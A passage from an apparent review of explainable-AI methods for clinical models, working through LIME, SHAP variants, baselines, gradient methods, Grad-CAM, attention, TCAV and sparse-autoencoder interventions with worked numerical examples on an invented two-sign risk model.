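| High lactate only | −0.125 |
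| Neither sign | −0.075 |

With equal numbers of patients in each group, these scores average zero, so the usual practice is to average their absolute values. This gives 0.10 for both blood pressure and lactate. The additive formula, 0.20A + 0.20B, also gives 0.10 for each. Readers therefore cannot tell from the ranking that one model contains a strong interaction and the other has none.

This kind of ranking also depends on the patients. If only 10% of patients had low blood pressure, its average score in the additive formula would fall from 0.10 to 0.036. Lactate would then appear far more important, although the formula still gives the two signs equal weights.

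Attention weights are hard to classify for a different reason. Innani and colleagues label them built in, because the network computes them while making its prediction. But they discuss them together with gradient-based heat maps, describe them as being in an "intermediate position", and say the weights need the same checks as post-hoc explanations. They cite studies in which the weights did not necessarily reflect how much a region mattered. The built-in label is correct, since deleting the weights would change the prediction. But it only describes where the weights come from, and interpreting them as importance scores may be wrong.

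The word "prototype" causes similar confusion. Innani and colleagues classify prototypes as post hoc and model-agnostic because their definition covers any familiar cases that resemble the input, but ProtoPNet's prototypes are built into the model.

A model's classification can also depend on how people use it. If a hospital discarded its black box and made predictions with the surrogate tree instead, the tree would become an interpretable model. Zhong discusses a more complicated case, CBM-zero, which converts a trained black box into a model that predicts from concepts. The conversion is a post-hoc step, but anyone who uses the converted model can read its final stage directly. An explanation should therefore state whether it describes the black box or the model derived from it.

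Hybrid methods combine several steps. One recommender system uses SHAP to find the features that matter most, then searches for a counterfactual that changes them. Zhong's framework, published in October 2026, keeps the usual labels but adds a record of each step: interpreting the data, reading the model, recording its outputs, post-hoc analysis, and choosing what to present. For every claim in the explanation, the record lists the source, the operation that produced it, any earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

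The record can help with a method such as EECE, which finds counterfactuals for random forests and is usually labelled "post-hoc counterfactual". It would also show that EECE reads the ends of the forest's branches, searches the regions they define and checks the forest's prediction for each candidate. It would include who decided which features can change, or mark that step as unresolved if nobody had. A doctor could then see whether a suggestion to lower a patient's lactate had any medical basis.

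The framework is still largely untested. Zhong applied it to many well-known methods but compared it with other schemes on only three hand-picked ones. No one else has repeated the classification to see whether the results agree, and no study has tested the framework with users.

### Labels and faithfulness

Two explanations can be classified the same way even if only one is faithful to the model. A surrogate tree that splits on both signs matches the invented model's predictions exactly. A smaller tree that splits only on blood pressure predicts a risk of 0.30 if it is low and 0.10 if it is not, so its predictions differ from the model's by 0.05 to 0.15. Both trees are post hoc, global and model-agnostic, and consist of rules about features.

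Speith suggests adding faithfulness as an axis and thinks the problem mainly affects model-agnostic methods, because they ignore the model's internals. This is too simple, since the larger surrogate tree is exact even though its developer needs only inputs and outputs, while attention weights come from inside the network and can still mislead. Schwalbe and Finzel instead treat faithfulness as something to measure for each explanation, which is better because the same method may work well on one model and badly on another.

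Methods classified the same way can also produce different explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP match in every column of the table, but they may score the same patient's features differently. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work showing that eight feature-attribution methods, including these two and integrated gradients, all amount to fitting a simple model near one case. The methods differ in which altered cases they count as near and how they penalise errors, and neither choice is part of the usual classification.

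The labels also do not show whether a doctor can use an explanation. Zhong notes that SHAP scores may be mathematically sound but meaningless to a user if the features are unnamed numbers from inside a network. Computing time also varies widely. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes, can require thousands of model runs for one pathology slide.

Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and describing where they disagree. This is safer than relying on one heat map, and agreement between methods of different kinds is more informative than agreement between two of the same kind. For example, two methods that both black out patches of a slide could produce the same error, because the network was not trained on tissue with black squares in it.

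## Explanations from inputs and outputs alone: LIME, SHAP and feature-effect plots

A hospital that cannot see inside a black-box model can still learn about it by changing the inputs and comparing the predictions. The simplest test is to switch off one feature. In the invented risk model, switching off either sign lowers the risk of a patient with both signs from 0.45 to 0.15. The two drops of 0.30 add up to 0.60, but this patient's risk is only 0.40 higher than that of a patient with neither sign. The sum is too large because each drop includes the full 0.20 from the interaction term. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this kind, combine several such comparisons into one score per feature, but in different ways.

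### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a letter, patches of an image or a patient's signs.
2. Create variants of the case by switching off random selections of these parts.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original case.
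5. Choose a few parts, fit a linear formula to the weighted predictions, and report its coefficients.

LIME looks for the formula *g* with the lowest value of

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's prediction for variant *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple formula's prediction, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, in practice a limit on the number of parts. The closeness weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between *z* and the original case, and σ is a width chosen by the user.

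The invented model has only four possible variants. If *D*² is the number of signs switched off and σ is about 1.2, the patient with both signs has a weight of 1, each variant with one sign has 0.5, and the variant with neither has 0.25. The best linear fit is

risk ≈ −0.039 + 0.233A + 0.233B

LIME therefore gives each sign a score of 0.233. The fit is imperfect even for the patient being explained, whose risk it puts at 0.428 instead of 0.45. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear near the case, and suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts can also limit the explanation. For example, switching off patches of a photograph cannot explain a model that calls every sepia-toned picture "retro".

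Even a rough explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labelled newsgroup messages as about Christianity or atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

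### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Machine learning uses the same rule to divide a prediction among the model's features. The calculation starts from a baseline case, changes its features to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much each change moves the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of making these changes.

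The baseline is a patient with neither sign. If blood pressure changes first, it raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, and lactate then raises it to 0.45. If lactate changes first, it raises the risk to 0.15, and blood pressure then raises it to 0.45. Low blood pressure therefore adds 0.10 in one order and 0.30 in the other, so its Shapley value is (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Lactate also gets 0.20, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.40.

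For *d* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in it. *v*(S) is the prediction when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

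- The scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline's.
- Two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A feature that never affects the prediction gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two models, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and it is easy to follow in the invented model. The model adds 0.10 to the baseline for low blood pressure, 0.10 for high lactate and a further 0.20 only when both are present. Each 0.10 must go to its own sign, because the other sign has no effect on it. The two signs must share the 0.20 equally, because their roles in it are interchangeable. Each sign therefore gets 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

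*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) named the resulting scores SHAP values. It showed that several existing explanation methods, including LIME, produce scores of the same additive form, but that only Shapley values satisfy the paper's version of the properties. LIME with its usual weights does not satisfy them; for example, it fitted a risk of 0.45 as 0.428.

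The proof applies only once someone has decided what *v*(S) means, including which baseline to use. It also does not show that splitting an interaction equally meets a doctor's needs. Blood pressure gets half of the 0.20 in 0.20AB because of the rule that interchangeable features should get equal scores, not because of anything in the formula itself.

### Why the scores differ

In the invented model, each method computes a weighted average of a sign's two possible effects, 0.30 with the other sign and 0.10 without it:

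| Method | Weight on 0.30 | Weight on 0.10 | Score for each sign | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the sign off | 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Add the sign to the baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

All of these scores are computed correctly, but they have different uses. The score of 0.300 is how much the prediction would change if the blood pressure were normal. Dividing the patient's extra risk fully between the two signs requires a rule such as Shapley's.

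Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify methods by how much of a feature's interactions with other features they include. Adding the feature to the baseline includes none of them, a Shapley value includes an equal share, and switching the feature off includes all of them. In their text example, a language model scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" as clearly positive. Although the word "but" lowered the score on its own, its Shapley value was positive because of its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

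*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that various attribution methods give the same result for additive models, which have no interactions between features, while other models require a choice of definition. For the additive formula 0.20A + 0.20B, all four methods in the table give 0.20. Attribution scores are therefore least ambiguous for models that people can read without them.

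### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact Shapley calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with different weights. If *k* of the *d* features have the patient's values, the weight is

(*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

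where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of subsets of size *k*. With ten features, a subset with one feature present has 70 times the weight of a subset with five. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *d*, which forces the formula to match the model exactly for the baseline and for the patient. In the invented model, this means that the two scores must add up to 0.40. The remaining two subsets treat the signs alike, so each sign gets 0.20. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all subsets always gives the Shapley values.

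A fit to a sample of subsets gives only an estimate, which can change from one run to the next. KernelSHAP mostly samples subsets with very few or nearly all of the features. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead choose a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random subset of that size. Their method cut the error by about half on average, compared with the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP software. They also proved that, for *n* features, a number of model runs roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough for a fit close to the best possible one. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves the estimates by adding interaction terms to the fitted formula.

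TreeSHAP needs no sampling of subsets, because it uses the structure of a tree. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how one version works. Suppose it compares the patient with both signs to a reference patient with neither. A mixture of the two patients ends at a particular leaf only if certain features come from the patient and certain others from the reference. This makes each leaf's contribution to the Shapley values easy to calculate. For the invented model written as a tree, the contributions are:

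| Leaf | Risk at the leaf | Score for blood pressure | Score for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 0.45 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.15 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| High lactate only | 0.15 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Neither sign | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Total | | +0.200 | +0.200 |

The leaf for both signs counts only when both values come from the patient, so each sign gets half of 0.45. The leaf for low blood pressure alone counts only when the blood pressure comes from the patient and the lactate from the reference, so the two signs get opposite scores.

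The original version, in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), tracks the proportion of all subsets that reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that product is about 2.3 million. By comparison, a table with 79 features has about 6 × 10²³ subsets.

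Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied TreeSHAP to three medical data sets. They estimated that model-agnostic methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute accurate scores for the kidney-disease data, and more than three years to compute scores that separate out interactions. For the invented model, scores that separate out interactions would be 0.10 for each sign and 0.20 for the pair, as in its formula. The researchers also used TreeSHAP to find mortality risk factors that were rare in the US population but had large effects, and to identify which features were making a hospital's model less accurate over time.

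TreeSHAP is fast but works only on tree-based models whose structure is available. If a vendor keeps the structure of its trees secret or sells a neural network, a hospital that wants SHAP values has to use a slower method such as KernelSHAP.

Lundberg and colleagues also argue that boosted trees with good explanations can be easier to interpret than a linear model. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a logistic regression put more and more weight on features unrelated to the outcome. This is a good argument against fitting linear models to nonlinear data, but not against readable models in general, since an EBM could also fit the curve.

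### Choosing a baseline

The Shapley values for the patient with both signs depend on whom the patient is compared with:

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Score for blood pressure | Score for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither sign | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| A patient with low blood pressure only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.300 |
| The 400 patients of the invented hospital | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

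Low blood pressure gets zero in the middle row because the baseline patient has it too. Sarpong and Commey use a similar example to show that two explanations can disagree without either being wrong.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation. For example, a blood pressure of zero is not neutral, and neither is the median in an intensive care unit, where the typical patient is already very ill.

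SHAP software usually averages over a set of background patients instead of using a single baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different background sets can produce different explanations for the same patient and model. According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data or the full data set as the background makes little difference if the two are similar, but a heavily skewed background can badly distort the scores. A hospital should therefore ask where a vendor's background patients came from. If they were mostly healthy outpatients, a ward patient's scores will largely reflect how ward patients differ from outpatients.

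*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that a feature's score can change with how the table records it, such as when ages are grouped into bands. In its example, an age of 30 is unusually low for the data set, but "under 50" is typical, so age seems less important after the grouping even though the person and the prediction are the same.

### Choosing what counts as close

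LIME's closeness weights have a similar effect. In the invented model, each sign scores 0.296 with a width of σ = 0.5 and 0.206 with σ = 3. The score approaches the 0.30 obtained by switching the sign off as the width shrinks, and the Shapley value of 0.20 as it grows. The second limit holds only because this model has no interactions among three or more features. Neither the model nor the patient determines the right width. A hospital can try several widths and check whether the order of the features changes, which is more useful than reporting one set of scores to three decimal places.

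### Filling in absent features when features are correlated

To calculate *v*(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S, which is difficult when features are correlated. Suppose a second hospital has 160 patients with both signs, 160 with neither, and 40 with each sign alone. The risk formula is unchanged. One of its patients has low blood pressure but normal lactate, which gives a risk of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.23.

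If only the blood pressure is known, the software can draw lactate values from all patients, half of whom have high lactate. The average prediction is then 0.30. Or it can draw them only from patients with low blood pressure, 80% of whom have high lactate, and the average is 0.39. These choices lead to different Shapley values:

| Source of the absent values | Score for blood pressure | Score for lactate |
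|---|---|---|
| All patients | +0.060 | −0.140 |
| Patients who match on the known value | +0.120 | −0.200 |
| Tree that asks about blood pressure first | +0.105 | −0.185 |
| Tree that asks about lactate first | +0.075 | −0.155 |

Every row adds up to −0.08, the difference between this patient's risk and the average, so a reader cannot tell from the total which choice someone made.

Drawing values from all patients tests the model on combinations that may be rare or impossible. Drawing from matching patients avoids this, but it can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a formula that used three of four features. When all four were highly correlated, adding the unused feature alone had as large an effect as adding any of the others alone, because it carried information about them. Such a score would mislead someone checking whether a model uses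 a patient's ethnicity, though it might suit someone asking what the patient's ethnicity reveals about the prediction.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using matching patients, but suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent. KernelSHAP normally makes this assumption, so its scores can differ from those given by the original definition, even with unlimited computing time. *RelShap* takes the filled-in values from a lookup table, which is meant to keep them consistent with relationships in the data.

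The last two rows of the table come from the original version of TreeSHAP, which fills in absent features using the proportion of training patients who went down each branch. The two trees make identical predictions for every patient, but their scores differ because their splits are in a different order. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the problem to an assumption that the feature at each split is independent of the rest. The newer version uses background patients instead, so its scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains. The software's default was the original method in 2019 and the newer one by 2023, so anyone who publishes SHAP scores for a tree model should state the setting as well as the software.

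### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after a developer shuffles one feature's values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the effects. In these terms, permutation importance removes one feature at a time, as switching a feature off does, but measures the error over a whole data set instead of a single prediction.

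At the first invented hospital, the model's mean squared error is 0.1375. Shuffling the blood pressure column raises it to 0.1625 on average, so the importance of blood pressure is 0.025. Lactate has the same importance.

Shuffling is unreliable when features are correlated. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, explain that it creates cases unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions may be meaningless. In a hospital where the two signs always occur together, a model that predicted a risk of 0.99 for patients with only one sign would make the same predictions as the invented model, because the hospital has no such patients. But shuffling blood pressure would create them, and the importance of blood pressure would be 0.29 instead of 0.025. Developers can instead shuffle values only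 among similar patients, but the result then measures how much a feature adds to what the others already reveal.

### Partial dependence plots

To draw a partial dependence plot, a developer sets one feature to the same value for every patient, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. At the first invented hospital, the average predicted risk is 0.10 with normal blood pressure and 0.30 with low blood pressure. The plot therefore shows a rise of 0.20, although the rise is 0.10 for half the patients and 0.30 for the other half.

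Averaging can hide an effect completely. In the earlier example where the risk is 0.9 for patients with exactly one sign and 0.1 for everyone else, the plot for blood pressure is a flat line at 0.5. A reader would conclude that blood pressure does not matter, even though changing it moves every patient's risk by 0.8, up for some and down for others. Individual conditional expectation plots draw a separate line for each patient, and here the lines would cross. These plots are easy to read for a few dozen patients, but thousands of lines need to be grouped or sampled first.

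### Global surrogate trees

A global surrogate tree, which imitates the black box, can match its predictions closely overall and still be badly wrong about them for some patients. Suppose the surrogate for the invented model splits on blood pressure first, and on lactate only if blood pressure is low. It accounts for 94% of the variation in the model's predictions. But it gives every patient with normal blood pressure a risk of 0.10, while the model's risk is 0.05 with normal lactate and 0.15 with high lactate. A doctor who relied on the tree would think the model ignores lactate in these patients, when high lactate triples their predicted risk. To catch such errors, the developer has to measure the match separately for each clinically important group of patients.

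## Explanations computed from a network's internals

A developer with full access to a neural network can use software to follow the network's arithmetic and compute how each input affects the output, without switching features off one at a time. The software can also examine the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

### The gradient

The gradient for an input is how much the output changes per unit of change in that input, when the change is tiny and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose that A and B in the invented risk model can take any value from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means moderately low blood pressure for A or moderately high lactate for B. The gradient is then 0.10 + 0.20B for blood pressure and 0.10 + 0.20A for lactate. For the patient with both signs, each gradient is 0.30, so if A fell from 1 to 0.99, the risk would fall by 0.003.

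The two gradients add up to 0.60, but the amount to be explained is 0.40. Switching the signs off one at a time produces the same overcount.

The main advantage of gradients is speed. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all inputs, whereas removing inputs one at a time takes at least one run per input, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side would need at least 150,528 runs. Colouring each pixel by its gradient gives the simplest kind of heat map. These maps tend to be speckled, so the SmoothGrad method adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps.

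The gradient can also be zero for an important input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output. The logistic curve also flattens. At a score of 0, the probability is 50% and the gradient is 0.25, but at a score of 7, the probability is 99.9% and the gradient is only 0.0009. Software often avoids this by taking the gradient of the score rather than the probability, but there can be flat stretches inside the network too.

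### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the case being explained. The score for input *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here *F* is the model, *x* is the case, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the invented model, the path from a patient with neither sign to one with both raises A and B together. Both equal α along the path, so each gradient is 0.10 + 0.20α, which rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. Each sign therefore scores 0.20, and the scores add up to the correct total of 0.40.

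In practice, software approximates the scores by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the path. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the patient's values, the two scores would be 0.205 each and add up to 0.41, an error of 0.01 from the exact total of 0.40.

Integrated gradients can give the same scores as Shapley values, but the two methods sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers say that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

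Integrated gradients gives the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal arithmetic differs. However, their outputs must match all along the path, not just for real patients. Suppose a second model replaces the term 0.20AB with 0.20A²B. If hospital records contain only 0s and 1s, the two models predict the same risk for every patient. But for the second model, integrated gradients gives blood pressure 0.233 and lactate 0.167, because the models differ at values between 0 and 1, which no patient has. The Shapley values remain 0.20 each because they use only the four combinations of 0s and 1s.

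The scores also depend on the choice of path. If blood pressure changed completely before lactate began to change, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.30. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. Sarpong and Commey note that such proofs rest on assumptions, because each applies only to kinds of attribution fixed in advance.

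For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. Since the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the area of air beside a collapsed lung could get very low scores even if the network relied on it. A white baseline would give a different map.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, explains convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responded at each place. Filters in later layers work on the maps from earlier ones, so they can respond to larger structures. To explain a prediction of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the software does the following:

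1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the pneumonia score with respect to every number in those maps.
3. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Change any negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the image as colours.

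The heat map is max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*M*ₖ), where *M*ₖ is a map and *w*ₖ is its weight. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A place where the maps have values of 4 and 3 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and appears in colour. A place with values of 1 and 4 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the map sometimes highlighted regions belonging to other classes. On an X-ray, the step also hides any evidence against pneumonia.

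The result is coarse because the last convolutional maps are small. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, they were 14 by 14 cells. If an X-ray covers 35 cm of the chest, each cell is 2.5 cm across, which is larger than many lung nodules. The smooth edges of the coloured areas come from enlarging the map and do not show that the network located anything precisely. Some pixel-level gradient methods produce sharp outlines, but their maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same when a photograph contains both animals.

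Grad-CAM shows where the evidence was but not what it was, because adding the maps together discards the information about which filters responded. A coloured patch over the lower left lung might reflect cloudy tissue, the edge of the heart or a tube. Looking at the maps separately would not show which, since they are not labelled with what they detect. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in an example where the heat map easily locates a cat but does not make clear why the network called it a "tiger cat".

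### Attention weights

Most language models, and many newer image models, use attention. In a language model, attention updates the numbers for a word by mixing in numbers from other words, in proportions set by the attention weights. A word's effect depends on both its weight and the numbers that the weight multiplies, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that the word is important.

Suppose a network multiplies a value of 0.1 for "patient" by a weight of 0.9, and a value of 2.0 for "pneumonia" by a weight of 0.1. "Patient" then contributes 0.09 to the total and "pneumonia" contributes 0.20, more than twice as much. If both words had the same value, any weights adding up to 1 would give the same total. This can easily happen in later layers, where the values for each word already contain information from the others.

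In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agreed with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of leaving out a word. They also tested whether very different weights would change the prediction. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights largely did not agree with the other measures, and very different weights largely did not change the prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the second test because Jain and Wallace searched for substitute weights separately for each input, which does not show that training could have produced a network with such weights. The objection is reasonable, but it only leaves open the possibility that attention is informative in a particular network, and anyone who wants to use it as an explanation still has to show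 that it is.

More recent comparisons offer weak evidence at best. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) applied several methods to a small language model that classifies film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful", while attention often highlighted punctuation and a marker at the start of the text. But Kancharla judged the results by eye, and the model may have used the marker to collect information from the whole sentence.

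In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays and sometimes change their answer when someone rewords the question. In a sample of 200 cases, the share of attention that fell within the area marked by radiologists was 8.4% when the answer changed and 14.2% when it did not. The researchers call this share an imperfect measure of whether a model uses the right part of the image.

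### Concept activation vectors

A dermatologist can use TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), to test whether a network relies on irregular streaks, which heat maps cannot show. The network does not need to be retrained. The user runs images with and without streaks through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for streaks rises fastest.

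TCAV then computes how the melanoma score would change if the layer's numbers moved slightly in that direction. If the layer had only two numbers, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and the streaks direction was (0.6, 0.8), the score would change by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14 per unit. TCAV reports the share of melanoma images for which this value is positive.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the network need not have been explicitly trained on the concept. In its example, a user might ask whether the score from a network that recognises doctors depends on the person being a woman. A heat map over the person's face could not show whether it does.

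However, the user has to think of the concept and find good examples of it. If most of the images with streaks came from one clinic, the direction might represent that clinic's camera instead. The usual score is also just the percentage of effects that are positive, so a concept that raised every melanoma score by a negligible amount would get 100%. Researchers can compare the result with those from directions learned from random images, which helps rule out chance but not a consistent difference between cameras.

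### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for units of meaning inside a network without a list of concepts. This is difficult to do by reading the network's own units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the numbers in a layer as a longer list, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the originals. In *SCALE* (2026), for example, the autoencoder turns the 1,536 numbers that describe a small piece of a pathology slide into 12,288:

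*z* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the original list, *z* is the longer one and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in *z*. Suppose the original numbers are (2, 2). The autoencoder could describe them with two entries of 2, one for each axis, which add up to 4, or with a single entry of 2.83 for the diagonal direction. The single entry has a smaller penalty, so if this combination is common in the data, training tends to give it its own entry.

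Researchers usually call the entries of *z* features, but "internal features" is clearer because these entries are not inputs to the model. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the images or passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, did this for two image networks, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. For each network, they chose the 100 internal features that responded most consistently to particular organs and had a language model that can read images describe them. A separate copy of the same model then tried to pick the right description for each feature from five options. It succeeded for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. This is evidence that the descriptions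 fit the images, but no clinician checked them, and the researchers did not test whether changing a feature changed a prediction. The scans also contained no disease.

The best autoencoders trained on a network with random weights reconstructed its activations about as well as those trained on the real networks, but the random network's internal features were poor at identifying anatomy. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not show that internal features mean anything.

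Labelling was much less successful for MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) had a language model label nearly all of 16,384 internal features. They tested whether the labels could predict which new examples would activate the features. Only 1.8% of the features had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level the researchers expected from guessing. The labelling model read only text, so it may have missed features that depend on the X-ray image.

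Feature labels based on general text can also be wrong for medical text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found an internal feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that often responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

### Testing labels by changing the network

Researchers can test whether an internal feature matters by setting it to zero, or raising it, and letting the network finish its calculation. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) applies this test to a system that grades prostate cancer. Pathologists assign tumour areas to pattern 3, 4 or 5, from least to most aggressive, by the shape of the glands. The researchers used pathologists' outlines to name 69 of 2,048 internal features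 after six of these shapes. They then removed the named features for each pattern and counted how many areas the system still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features that were active about as often as the named ones.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned | Range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
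| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The system clearly depends on the named features, although nearly half of the pattern 4 areas remained after their removal. The evidence for the names is weaker, because Zafeiriou and colleagues checked them by comparing maps of the features with pathologists' outlines, without intervening. The maps matched the outlines with an AUROC of 0.949 for cords of tumour cells but 0.719 for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour). Only 3 of the 12 features named after solid groups of cells responded most strongly to solid groups, because most also belonged to the set for cords. Removing these 12 features eliminated 81% of the pattern 5 areas, but this cannot show whether the solid groups or the cords mattered. The grading network also learned from the internal features during training, so the method is not purely post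 hoc.

Interventions on MAIRA-2 were less precise. Bouzid and colleagues raised one well-labelled internal feature at a time and had a language model compare the reports before and after. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way with no other changes. Raising a feature labelled as immediate notification by telephone added a small collapsed lung to one patient's report. The label described when the feature was active but did not predict the effect of changing it.

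Sadanandan and Behzadan intervened on the internals of MedGemma 4B, a medical model that reads images and text, to investigate why rewording a question changed its answers. One internal feature was highly active for formal questions, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?", and much less active for casual ones. In 158 cases where the answer had changed, undoing the change in this feature moved the balance between yes and no 44.8% of the way back on average and restored the original answer in 23. Setting the feature to zero for all questions cut the rate of changed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question in one standard form cut the rate only to 12.4%, but it reduced accuracy less and required no access to the network's internals.

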